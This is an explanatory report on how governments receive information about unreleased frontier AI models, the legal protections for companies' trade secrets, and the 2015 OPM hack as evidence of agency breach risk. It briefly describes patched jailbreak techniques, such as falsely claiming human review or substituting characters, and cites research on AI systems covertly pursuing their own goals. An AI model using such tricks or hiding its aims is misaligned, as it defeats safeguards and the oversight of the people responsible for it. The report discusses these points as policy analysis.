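# Leak and espionage risk when governments hold information about unreleased AI models

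## What do companies tell governments about unreleased AI, and why do some object?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually have a new one for weeks or months before the public does. During that time their staff test the model, fix its faults and often use it inside the company. Governments have begun asking for information about models at this stage, mainly to learn whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological or chemical weapon. Pre-release information is anything a developer tells or shows a government about a model before its public release, including access to the model.

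Companies regard much of the information they give governments about unreleased AI as trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The common-sense worry is that an agency holding a company's secrets is one more place to take them from, through espionage (covert collection by or for a foreign state, through hacking or through people) or a leak (deliberate or careless disclosure by someone with authorised access).

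VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told US officials of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that protects encrypted data. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which leads the classified assessment of frontier models' cyber capabilities, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei adds that the labs handle their own security, so the officials seem to have feared theft from the companies rather than from the agencies they had told.

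### What a developer can hand over

Developers can share anything from a notice that a model exists to the model itself. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it without the developer. With query access, an official can send the model questions or tasks and read its responses, but doesn't receive the weights. Most public models have safeguards, meaning training and filters that make them refuse dangerous requests, and testers often want a version without them.

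The items below are listed roughly from least to most sensitive. Both the ranking and the entries are judgements. For example, training methods may be worth more to a well-equipped rival than a copy of the weights.

| Item | What a rival company gains | What a criminal gains | What a foreign state gains | How fast the value fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model exists | Warning of a launch | Little, beyond a tip for trading shares | A rough idea of the developer's lead | Gone on launch day |
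| Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | A view of how the developer uses AI in its own research | Weak points to try; material for extortion | The same view, plus signs of which controls failed | Months, or until the developer fixes the fault |
| Test results | A target to beat, and hints of which approaches work | A guide to which model to misuse | Early warning of new cyber abilities, and a guide to what to steal | Weeks or months, until public tests replace them |
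| Newly found vulnerabilities | Little | A way into other people's systems, to use or sell | The same, for spying or sabotage | Soon after a patch for ordinary software; years for encryption in wide use |
| Query access | Answers on which to train its own model | A hacking assistant | Both of these | On release day, if release comes |
| Access with safeguards reduced | The same answers, with fewer refusals | Help that the public version refuses | Help with attacks and weapons research | Slowly, since the public never gets this version |
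| Training methods | Months of research saved | Something to sell | A faster domestic industry | When others publish or rediscover them |
| Model weights | The product itself, though hard to use openly | A model that nobody can switch off, or something to ransom | A model to run, alter and copy at will | As better models appear |

Much of the last column depends on how far behind the thief is. After the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, experts put Chinese AI seven to ten months behind American AI, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece. By that estimate, a Chinese developer who stole a finished method would gain at most ten months, because it would have developed the method by then anyway. The gain could last longer if the stolen model can do AI research, since it would then speed up the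 thief's next model too. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that with China's energy supply and readiness to build at scale, such a theft could shift the global balance of power.

Some of what companies share with governments loses its value to a rival once the model is released, while the rest keeps most of its value. A rival with query access can train a cheaper model on a model's answers, a technique called distillation. The NSA (2026), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned in September that China-based companies were doing this to US models on an industrial scale. A stolen government login would add only a few weeks' head start, though, because a rival can use an ordinary account once the model is on sale. The exception is a model that the developer withholds, since there is no known date when early access to it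 would lose its value. Anthropic, for example, withheld the first version of its Mythos model from the public because of its ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

For weights, the launch date matters less than whether a government has a copy at all. Companies that sell access to closed models keep guarding the weights after launch, and stealing them a few weeks after release is nearly as useful as stealing them a few weeks before. But a thief who waits many months will always be behind, which is why AI Frontiers' commentary treats internal models as the most valuable target.

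Vulnerabilities vary more than anything else on the list in how long their details stay useful to a spy. Anthropic's earlier work with CAISI revealed that a user could get past a model's safeguards by claiming that human review had taken place, or by substituting characters. Anthropic then patched these holes, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), so a spy who read the finding today would learn little of use. The encryption weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found are at the other extreme. The companies said in December that these weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, so the details lose their value only as fast as banks, governments and everyone else move to those standards.

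Developers cannot always remove the valuable part of a document and send the rest. A person with knowledge of past dealings told reporters for Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. A test report that explains how a developer got a model to do something new may contain algorithmic insight, or knowledge of how to build or train a model better, which a reader can remember without copying the document.

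### Who receives it

CAISI is the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to its NIST page, but it was still CAISI when it signed its latest agreements.

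Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on May 5, 2026, bringing the total to five developers. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from across government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. NIST did not say whether developers hand over the models' weights or only let CAISI query the models, which largely determines what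 a thief could steal from the government.

SecureWorld counted every major US frontier lab as a participant in May. That overstated participation, since the government was still asking Meta to share its models for review in June, according to *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026).

CAISI has no permanent legal standing and its place inside the government is unsettled, so it is hard for a company to know who will see its files. According to an Associated Press story from November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI's staff were reporting informally to a White House office. In June, Senator Ted Budd had written to two White House officials about reports that the unit had orders to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

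The NSA gets its role from an executive order of June 2, 2026, under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models," but did not disclose whether any developer had yet given the agency an unreleased one. According to Defense One, "access" might mean that the NSA uses a model through a service the company controls, runs a version inside a government environment, or receives access in order to test the security of classified networks. A version inside a government environment is a government copy, meaning pre-release information stored on systems that a government controls, while using the model through the company's service need not create one.

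VandeHei reports that by December the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. Outsiders cannot check the terms of the testing. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that organisations from both left and right wrote to ask for the framework's release.

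Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, also tests models before release, and leading labs give it access voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them, and Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" of testing the latest models but would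 not promise that the arrangement would last.

California and the European Union rely more on documents. Under SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, can demand technical documentation and evaluate models itself. This documentation covers how the developer trained the model, so it may be far more sensitive than anything California receives. In Washington, President Trump's AI task force said on October 9, 2026 that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to the Straits Times article.

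### Why some researchers want agencies to know more

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that governments know too little about internal deployment, which means making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Most of the researchers work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They expect the most capable systems to be used inside companies first. They also argue that companies using such systems to automate their own research have a growing reason to keep them from competitors, perhaps for the systems' whole working lives. A government that looks only at public releases would miss these systems.

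Stix and colleagues worry most about two dangers. A system that covertly pursues its own goals could end up doing the research on its successors without anyone detecting it. Or a company whose research suddenly accelerates could gather enough power, unobserved, to disrupt democratic institutions. One of their remedies is "targeted transparency", in which developers would share information about a system's capabilities, evaluations and safety measures with cleared staff and relevant agencies before internal use begins. These items are in the upper half of the table, and the proposal does not call for sharing weights. Stix and colleagues also suggest that the government offer companies access to energy and better security in exchange for this transparency.

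Fear of theft can be a reason to tell the government more. The Cipher Brief's commentary warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about advanced American AI than American national security leaders do, and that companies cannot hold off a foreign state alone. AI Frontiers' commentary also calls for the government to require companies to disclose more about their internal models and their plans for protecting them. Both commentaries assume that unreleased models are worth stealing, and the objection to disclosure rests on the same assumption.

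### The trade-secret objection

The objection has four premises:

1. Pre-release information is valuable to people who do not have it.
2. The agencies that receive it are targets for spies and leakers, who sometimes succeed.
3. Each additional holder adds a route to theft, and the developer cannot close that route.
4. Nobody can undo the loss of a secret.

From these four premises, objectors conclude that developers should give governments less information before release, or none. The premises show only that disclosure carries a risk of harm. To reach their conclusion, objectors must also hold that the expected harm outweighs what the public gains from the review. Someone can accept all four premises and still favour disclosure, just as people file tax returns even though they know that hackers break into tax offices.

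Complaints about cost or delay are separate from concerns about theft. Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer of Noma Security, told SecureWorld that government review must "avoid becoming a bottleneck or a checkbox exercise". A quick, cheap and competent review would satisfy her, but not someone who fears theft, because the agency could still lose the files it reviewed.

Mandatory reporting would strengthen the objection, since companies could no longer decline to share information. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to report to it regularly on their training, safety tests and security measures. The proposal relied on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. CAISI's agreements and the NSA's access programme are voluntary.

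More recently, companies have raised the same concern about recipients other than governments. Anthropic and OpenAI worried that outside evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. The parties also discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also lobbied against laws that protect whistleblowers, arguing that these laws could expose trade secrets, according to Drew in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

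The fear about staff applies fairly well to agencies, because the same people move between labs and government. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was briefly CAISI's director in 2026, until White House officials raised concerns about ties to Anthropic. Still, five companies agreed to let CAISI test unreleased models, and developers frequently provide versions with reduced safeguards, which suggests they don't consider every disclosure to an agency reckless. But a company that shares voluntarily can withhold whatever it most fears losing, so its agreement reveals little about how it would view a compulsory demand for training methods or weights.

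Each premise needs different evidence. The material's value can be judged by how quickly rivals catch up without it and by what thieves have targeted. The danger at agencies can be judged from past incidents, including the 2015 hack of the US Office of Personnel Management, thefts from regulators that hold company filings, and leaks by officials. Testing the claim that sharing adds a route for theft means looking at the developer's own defences, since an agency adds little risk if a spy can get the same file more easily from the company. The added risk also depends on the form of access, because there is less to steal from an agency whose officials read documents in a controlled room or query a model that the company hosts. The loss is permanent in that a competitor who learns a secret still knows it after the official who leaked it is punished under confidentiality statutes. This matters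 less if the secret would have expired before the thief could use it, as with a launch date, and most if it would have kept its value for years, as with a weakness in encryption.

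## What does the law protect once an agency holds a trade secret?

A developer might send CAISI a report on the risks of a model that it so far uses only inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such a report cover the model's capabilities, tasks, safeguards and rules for use. Some of this information would interest a rival. The share of computing power that goes to internal models could reveal the company's research strategy, or a new training run well before release. An account of where the company uses the model in training its successors could reveal how the model works, and a description of the monitoring could help someone evade it. The paper therefore recommends that developers publish high-level summaries and give the sensitive details privately to regulators or trusted outsiders.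 Whether a developer should do so depends partly on what the regulator may do with those details.

### What officials may disclose

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. The statute, codified as *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021), covers what an official learns on the job or from a report filed with the agency, if it concerns a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or "style of work", among other things. The risk report would almost certainly qualify, even the parts that aren't strictly trade secrets. An official who breaks the law faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their job.

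The Act also binds some private-sector employees formally assigned to an agency, but it does not mention ordinary contractors. A developer whose report may reach an outside evaluator would therefore want a contract that binds the evaluator too.

To convict, prosecutors must prove that the official knew that agency policy, a regulation or a law forbade the disclosure, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived section of its manual for prosecutors. That makes the Act better suited to deliberate leaks than to careless ones, but prosecutors rarely use it for either. Syracuse University's Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse counted two prosecutions under the Act in fiscal year 2026, before the year had ended. Such a low number is hard to interpret. Officials may seldom leak trade secrets, or agencies may seldom catch them. Prosecutors can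 also bring other charges, such as those the manual mentions for stealing government information or passing it on. The threat of losing a government job also does little to deter someone who is about to join a rival lab.

The Act restrains agencies as well as individuals. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) the Supreme Court held that it also applies to formal decisions by an agency's head. CAISI's director therefore could not post the report online, even to inform the public, unless another law authorised the release.

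### What the public may request

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone, including a journalist or a competitor, ask a federal agency for its records. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets, along with commercial or financial information that it obtained from a person and that is privileged or confidential.

"Trade secret" has a narrower meaning under FOIA than in most other law. Some federal appeals courts require a direct relationship between the secret and the process of making something, according to the Department of Justice's FOIA guide. A training method might meet that test, but a list of employees allowed to use the model probably would not. To protect the list, the company would have to show that it was confidential commercial information.

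From 1974, courts generally treated information as confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. The case that ended this test began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture for five years of figures on how much each store took in food stamps. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the amounts. After a two-day trial, a judge found the predictions of competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the figures.

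The department did not plan to appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade group, stepped in to continue the case. It lost again but won 6–3 at the Supreme Court in June 2019, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The majority gave "confidential" its dictionary meaning of private or secret. Commercial information qualifies at least when its owner actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer no longer has to prove how a competitor would profit from its risk report, which would be awkward to do in open court.

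The ruling also ended the distinction between voluntary and compulsory submissions. Since 1992, the federal appeals court in Washington had protected information that a company volunteered if the company didn't usually publish it, but kept the stricter test for information that the government required. The Supreme Court saw no good reason to give the word "confidential" two meanings. If Congress made reporting to CAISI compulsory, the reports would face the same test as voluntary ones do now.

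The Court left open whether an assurance of privacy is always necessary, but the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to look for one. An agency can give the assurance in a letter, in a regulation or on its website, and a long history of keeping similar records private can count as an implied one. But if an agency announces that it will publish what it receives, the information stops being confidential once a company submits it. Without an express promise, a company also can't normally expect privacy for the kind of record that the agency has disclosed in the past. CAISI has published test findings before, so a developer that wants its results kept private should get the promise in writing.

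Companies have some chance to contest a release. Agencies have long notified a company before disclosing its information and asked for its views. A company that fails to persuade the agency can go to court, as the carmaker Chrysler did in the 1979 case. The grocers' success shows that an industry can keep litigating after the agency has given up. These options depend on the release being official and the company hearing about it in advance.

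### When the government has to pay

The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court decided that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing the health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. A 1978 law allowed the EPA to disclose much of this data to the public and to use it in judging competitors' applications. Monsanto argued that both practices took its property.

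The Court agreed that the data were property to the extent that Missouri law treated them as trade secrets. Whether the EPA had to pay depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, which varied because the law had changed twice.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | Confidentiality rule at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | None for health and safety data in the pesticide law | No |
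| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | An explicit guarantee for data that Monsanto had marked as trade secrets, if the EPA agreed | Yes, if the data were trade secrets and arbitration did not make good the loss |
| From October 1, 1978 | Advance notice that the EPA could disclose most health and safety data | No |

The first row matters most to a developer that shares a report informally. Monsanto pointed out that the Trade Secrets Act already made it a crime for officials to disclose such data without authority. The Court replied that the Act "is not a guarantee of confidentiality to submitters of data". Without an express promise, a company in a closely regulated industry had to accept that the government might one day publish its data. The Act also didn't stop the EPA from using one company's data to assess another's product. CAISI could presumably also use one lab's test methods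 on another lab's models, unless it had agreed not to.

A developer that gives CAISI its report under a written confidentiality agreement is in a position closer to Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978. The executive order of June 2, 2026 also has a confidentiality clause, which may help developers that share models under the order. But Congress could put future reports in the same position as the data in the last row by passing a law that specifies in advance what the agency may publish. The Court found no taking of that data because Monsanto knew the conditions, they served a legitimate public purpose, and the company got permission to sell pesticides in return. A developer that had to report on an internal model and got nothing in exchange could argue that its case was different.

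xAI has already used this kind of argument to challenge California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post information about their training data online. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that a court denied xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The law therefore stayed in force while the case continued.

Sharing information without a promise of confidentiality can also weaken the developer's claim that it is a trade secret. The Court in *Monsanto* noted that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right. Federal officials have such a duty under the Trade Secrets Act, so sending a report to CAISI is very different from publishing it, but the Act does not cover state officials or foreign regulators. If the developer later sued over a former employee taking the same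 information to a competitor, the defendant could argue that the developer had not taken reasonable steps to protect it.

Even a company with a strong claim usually gets money rather than a court order blocking disclosure. A lower court had barred the EPA from applying the disclosure rules, and the Supreme Court overturned that order because Monsanto could seek compensation from the government afterwards.

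### What the AI laws add

Federal trade secret law is general, but California, New York and the European Union have written confidentiality rules specifically for AI. The comparison below uses the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), which contains the reporting rules of the state's RAISE Act as amended, and the EU AI Act's *Article 78*. New York's rules take effect on January 1, 2027.

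| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (Article 78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may see the material | For reports on internal use, staff of the Office of Emergency Services with a specific need to know | For reports on internal use, staff whom the responsible office has authorised | The European Commission, national authorities and others who help apply the Act, all under a duty of confidentiality |
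| Who may receive it next | For incident and whistleblower reports: the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | For incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk: other governmental entities, at the office's discretion | Other EU authorities, and regulators outside the EU that have a suitable confidentiality arrangement |
| What happens after a breach | The reporting section sets no penalty for the official and no duty to tell the developer | The same | The article sets no penalty and no duty to tell the developer; other EU or national law may apply |

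New York will require the same summaries of internal-use risk as California, normally every three months. Both states exempt these summaries, and reports of critical safety incidents, from their public-records laws. This protects developers more firmly than Exemption 4 does, because they don't have to show that a particular document is confidential.

The two laws differ more on what happens next. California's list of what officials may pass on includes incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but not the quarterly summaries, which New York's list does include. California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and a developer's cybersecurity before they send a report on, while in New York this is optional. California also requires its agency to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access, while New York's standard is reasonable precautions. So the hypothetical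 risk report could be shared more widely from New York, and the developer would have less say about it. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the report and have power to write its own rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Those rules could reduce the differences between the two states.

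State exemptions don't apply to federal agencies. If California sent an incident report to a federal agency, a journalist could request it under FOIA, and the developer would again have to rely on Exemption 4. New York's law extends its exemption to reports that the office passes to other governmental entities, but the exemption is only from New York's own records law.

New York's law can also increase the number of copies. Both states may let developers meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. In New York, a developer that does so must still send the state a copy of each report when it sends the report to federal authorities. This helps New York's officials respond to an incident, but it also creates a second place from which the report could be stolen.

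The EU's rules cover more people. Article 78 of the AI Act binds anyone involved in applying the Act, including independent experts appointed by the European Commission, whom the US Trade Secrets Act might not cover. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out how it appoints these experts and how developers must give it access to a model. The EU's rules also cover the technical documentation, which Margoni and King (2026) describe as one tier of the AI Act's disclosure system for general-purpose models.

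Article 78 also limits how much data a thief could steal. Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risk and using their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete them as soon as they no longer need them. Neither state's reporting rules require deletion. If the risk report described a flaw that the developer fixed in a month, a European authority might have to delete its copy soon afterwards, while California could keep its copy for years. The deletion rule helps only if authorities follow it, and an authority that expects a long investigation has a good reason to keep the files.

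The penalties in these laws fall mainly on companies. In California, for example, *§ 22757.15* of the Business and Professions Code (2025) penalises large developers that fail to publish or transmit required documents. Under SB 53, a developer could face a heavier penalty for sending its summary late than an official would for giving that summary to a competitor, although the official might be breaking another law.

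### The case for publishing more

Rules that protect companies' secrets can also make it harder to scrutinise the government's decisions. On September 1, 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued two White House offices and the departments of Commerce and the Treasury under FOIA. It wanted the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models before release, and asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on.

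Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, presents the organisation's argument that officials are now choosing which companies may release products and which customers may use them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. Allen adds that the administration has punished AI companies before for restricting the use of their technology, so the public shouldn't have to trust it to apply secret rules fairly. This is one side's case in a lawsuit, but the rejections VandeHei reported suggest that the framework matters a great deal, even if it is formally voluntary.

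Most of what Protect Democracy asked for is not a trade secret. Exemption 4 covers information that the government obtains from someone else, which doesn't obviously include the White House's own rules. The government might have other grounds for withholding those rules, such as national security. The names of the participating companies are harder to classify, because competitors might infer from a name that a new model is coming. The government could publish its whole procedure without disclosing any part of a developer's risk report.

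Test results are harder to handle, because the public can learn from a result that a model is dangerous while a rival learns from it what the model can do. Exemption 4 also applies less clearly to results that CAISI's own staff produced than to a report the company wrote. SB 53 is an attempt to separate what the public should see from what developers can withhold. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why. From 2027, California must also publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the incidents it has reviewed, though there are so few large developers that readers may still be able to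 guess which one was involved.

### If a foreign service steals the report

None of these laws does much to stop a foreign intelligence service from copying the report from an agency's network, as hackers have copied company filings from other regulators. Prosecutors couldn't use the Trade Secrets Act to charge an official whose password the hackers used, because the official didn't knowingly disclose anything. They could charge the hackers under other laws, but would struggle to arrest people acting for a foreign government. Exemption 4 only lets an agency withhold trade secrets from people who request records, so it doesn't prevent theft. California's duty to protect reports from unauthorised access and the EU's cybersecurity rule are aimed at theft, but a capable attacker could still steal the report from an agency that follows both. Deleting the report is more reliable, but it doesn't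 help while the review is under way.

A developer would also find it hard to recover its losses. *Monsanto* was about data that the EPA itself chose to use or release. After a hack, the developer would have to persuade a court that the government had taken its property, even though the government was also a victim of the theft. If it succeeded, the court would still have to value a lead over competitors that might have lasted three months or three years. Even after the developer was paid, the competitor would still know the training method. And if the report described an unpatched weakness in widely used software, much of the damage would fall on that software's users, who could not claim compensation for the loss of a secret they never owned.

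## What did the 2015 OPM hack show, and are civilian agencies safer now?

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's human-resources agency. When hackers broke into its network, it also held background checks on people who had applied for security clearances, which allow access to secret information. Applicants had to disclose details such as their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. The hackers, whom security companies tie to China, copied millions of these files. The theft is good evidence that a civilian agency can lose some of the government's most sensitive records, but an agency that tests AI differs from OPM in several ways that affect the risk.

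Much of the public account comes from *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report that the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff wrote after a year-long investigation. The committee's *OPM* (2016) is the transcript of a June 2015 hearing at which it questioned OPM's leaders, soon after the theft became public.

### How the hackers got in

The hackers first got into OPM's systems in July 2012, according to Identity Week. OPM learned of them in March 2014, when US-CERT, the federal team that helps agencies respond to hacks, told OPM that a third party had seen data leaving its network. By then the hackers had what Jason Chaffetz, the committee's Republican chairman, called a "roadmap" of OPM's systems, according to Dark Reading.

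OPM and US-CERT watched the hackers for about two months, until the hackers put keyloggers (programs that record what someone types) on the machines of several people with access to sensitive servers. The keyloggers would probably soon have given the hackers the passwords to those servers. On May 27 the defenders shut down servers and cleaned the infected machines in an operation they called the Big Bang, according to The Register (2016). Jeff Wagner, OPM's director of IT security operations, said that "we didn't want to keep them around any longer than we had to", according to the Associated Press story *Missed opportunities to stop OPM cyber breach spelled out* in the Daily Herald.

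The Big Bang missed a second intruder. According to Krebs on Security's *Congressional Report Slams OPM on Data Breach* (2016), this intruder had logged in with a contractor's credentials on May 7, while OPM was watching the original hackers. A stolen password was enough because OPM did not require two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a card or a code. The intruder installed PlugX, a program for controlling a computer remotely, and created a backdoor to the network.

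This intruder logged in with a contractor's credentials and over the next several months copied background checks, personnel files and finally fingerprints. OPM did not notice until April 2015, eleven months after the login, when a contract employee there uncovered the theft.

OPM first said that the intrusions it found in 2014 and 2015 were unconnected, but the committee's staff concluded that they were probably connected and possibly coordinated. The staff blamed two groups, Axiom and Deep Panda, which had used similar malware, infrastructure and methods. These similarities are weaker evidence of coordination than they seem, because Chinese hacking companies also sell tools and stolen access to one another. If the groups did cooperate, the intruder of May 2014 may already have had a map of the network when it broke in.

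### What they took

The hackers took background-check data on 21.5 million people and personnel files on 4.2 million current and former federal employees. OPM eventually estimated that they also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. These groups overlap, so the total number of victims is smaller than the sum. Many victims had never applied for a clearance, but their information was in the file of someone who had, such as a husband or wife.

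The Interior Department held some of OPM's stolen personnel records in a shared data centre that it ran for other agencies. Employees who trusted OPM with their files were therefore also relying on Interior's security, probably without knowing it.

The government took months to establish who the victims were. OPM first announced that it had lost data on about four million federal employees, then in July 2015 said that background-check data on 21.5 million people had been stolen. The Defense Department finished its initial notification of those people in December, eight months after OPM discovered the theft.

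OPM kept such poor records of activity on its network that the country will never know for certain what the hackers copied, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). The congressional committee's staff also accused OPM of failing to preserve evidence after the theft. CyTech, a security company, had demonstrated its forensic equipment at OPM in April 2015. OPM returned the equipment in August with all its data deleted, though it later let the committee inspect a sample of the images the equipment had collected.

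Victims got identity-theft protection through a government-wide contract worth an estimated $500 million. That helps if a criminal opens a credit card in someone's name, but it doesn't stop a foreign intelligence service from reading about the person's debts. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said there was "no fixing it" and that the files would remain useful to China until the people in them "age off", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

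### Why OPM failed to stop them

OPM's inspector general, its internal watchdog, had been reporting a "material weakness" in the agency's data security since 2007. In 2009 the inspector general blamed a lack of leadership and policy, and in 2010 a shortage of staff. OPM's technology office disputed the 2012 finding, arguing partly that OPM had lost no sensitive data that year. The inspector general replied that OPM had lost sensitive data or released it without authorisation in numerous incidents.

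The audit of November 2014 came out while the intruder was already in the network. It found that:

- 11 of OPM's 47 major systems lacked a valid security authorisation, which is a formal decision that a system is safe enough to run. Five of the 11 belonged to the office in charge of OPM's technology.
- OPM had no complete inventory of its servers, databases and network devices.
- OPM did not require multi-factor authentication, despite instructions from the White House budget office.
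- Most systems had plans for fixing known weaknesses that were 120 days overdue.

Chaffetz went too far when he told the hearing that the security of the 11 systems was therefore "completely outdated and unknown", because an expired authorisation doesn't let anyone in by itself. The missing inventory is more worrying, because nobody can patch or monitor a server they have forgotten about.

OPM also couldn't rely on the rest of the government to catch what it missed. The Department of Homeland Security monitored federal networks with a system called EINSTEIN, but Chaffetz complained that it detected only known intruders, which made it useless against the OPM hackers.

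The committee's staff blamed OPM's leaders for failing to give security enough of the agency's resources. They called it "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology", according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*. Chaffetz pointed out that the government as a whole was spending almost $80 billion a year on information technology. In June 2014, after discovering the original hackers, OPM awarded a contract to improve its infrastructure, unaware that another intruder was still inside.

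The House Oversight Committee's summary of its findings says the breach "was preventable". The report itself is more cautious, saying that basic controls and a faster rollout of modern security tools could have delayed, limited or "potentially prevented" the theft, according to FedSmith (2016). The report's claim is easier to defend because two-factor authentication would probably have stopped someone who had only a contractor's password, but might not have stopped the original hackers. They were skilled and had been in the network for almost two years, so they might have known enough about it to find another way in.

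OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, told the hearing that the agency was working to reduce the weaknesses the intrusions had exposed. A year later her successor, Beth Cobert, responded to the staff report by listing security upgrades and asking Congress for continued funding. The staff also accused OPM of misleading Congress and the public about the damage.

Robinson (2016) notes in *The final word on the OPM breach?* that the committee's Democrats rejected at least part of the report. Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat, objected that it paid too little attention to federal contractors. His objection is reasonable, since the theft depended on a contractor's login. It matters for AI too, because an agency that hires outside evaluators has to worry about their passwords as well as its own.

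### Would an AI agency be like OPM?

An agency that tests AI has far fewer files to steal than OPM did. OPM kept a huge central store of personal records on old systems, while CAISI had completed a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026, and its findings on older models have presumably lost much of their value. A small collection is easier to guard, since staff can keep it on a few separate machines and investigate every unexpected login, but it's also quicker to steal. The OPM intruder spent months copying files, whereas a thief could copy a hundred-page test report in seconds, and a transfer that small would hardly stand out in an agency's outgoing traffic.

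AI files also tend to go out of date sooner than background checks, which can be useful to a spy for forty years. This limits the harm from a single theft, but does little against an intruder who stays. Someone who spent eleven months undetected in an office that receives quarterly risk summaries would get three or four, each current when it arrived. The intruder could also wait for something that stays useful longer, such as a description of a new training method.

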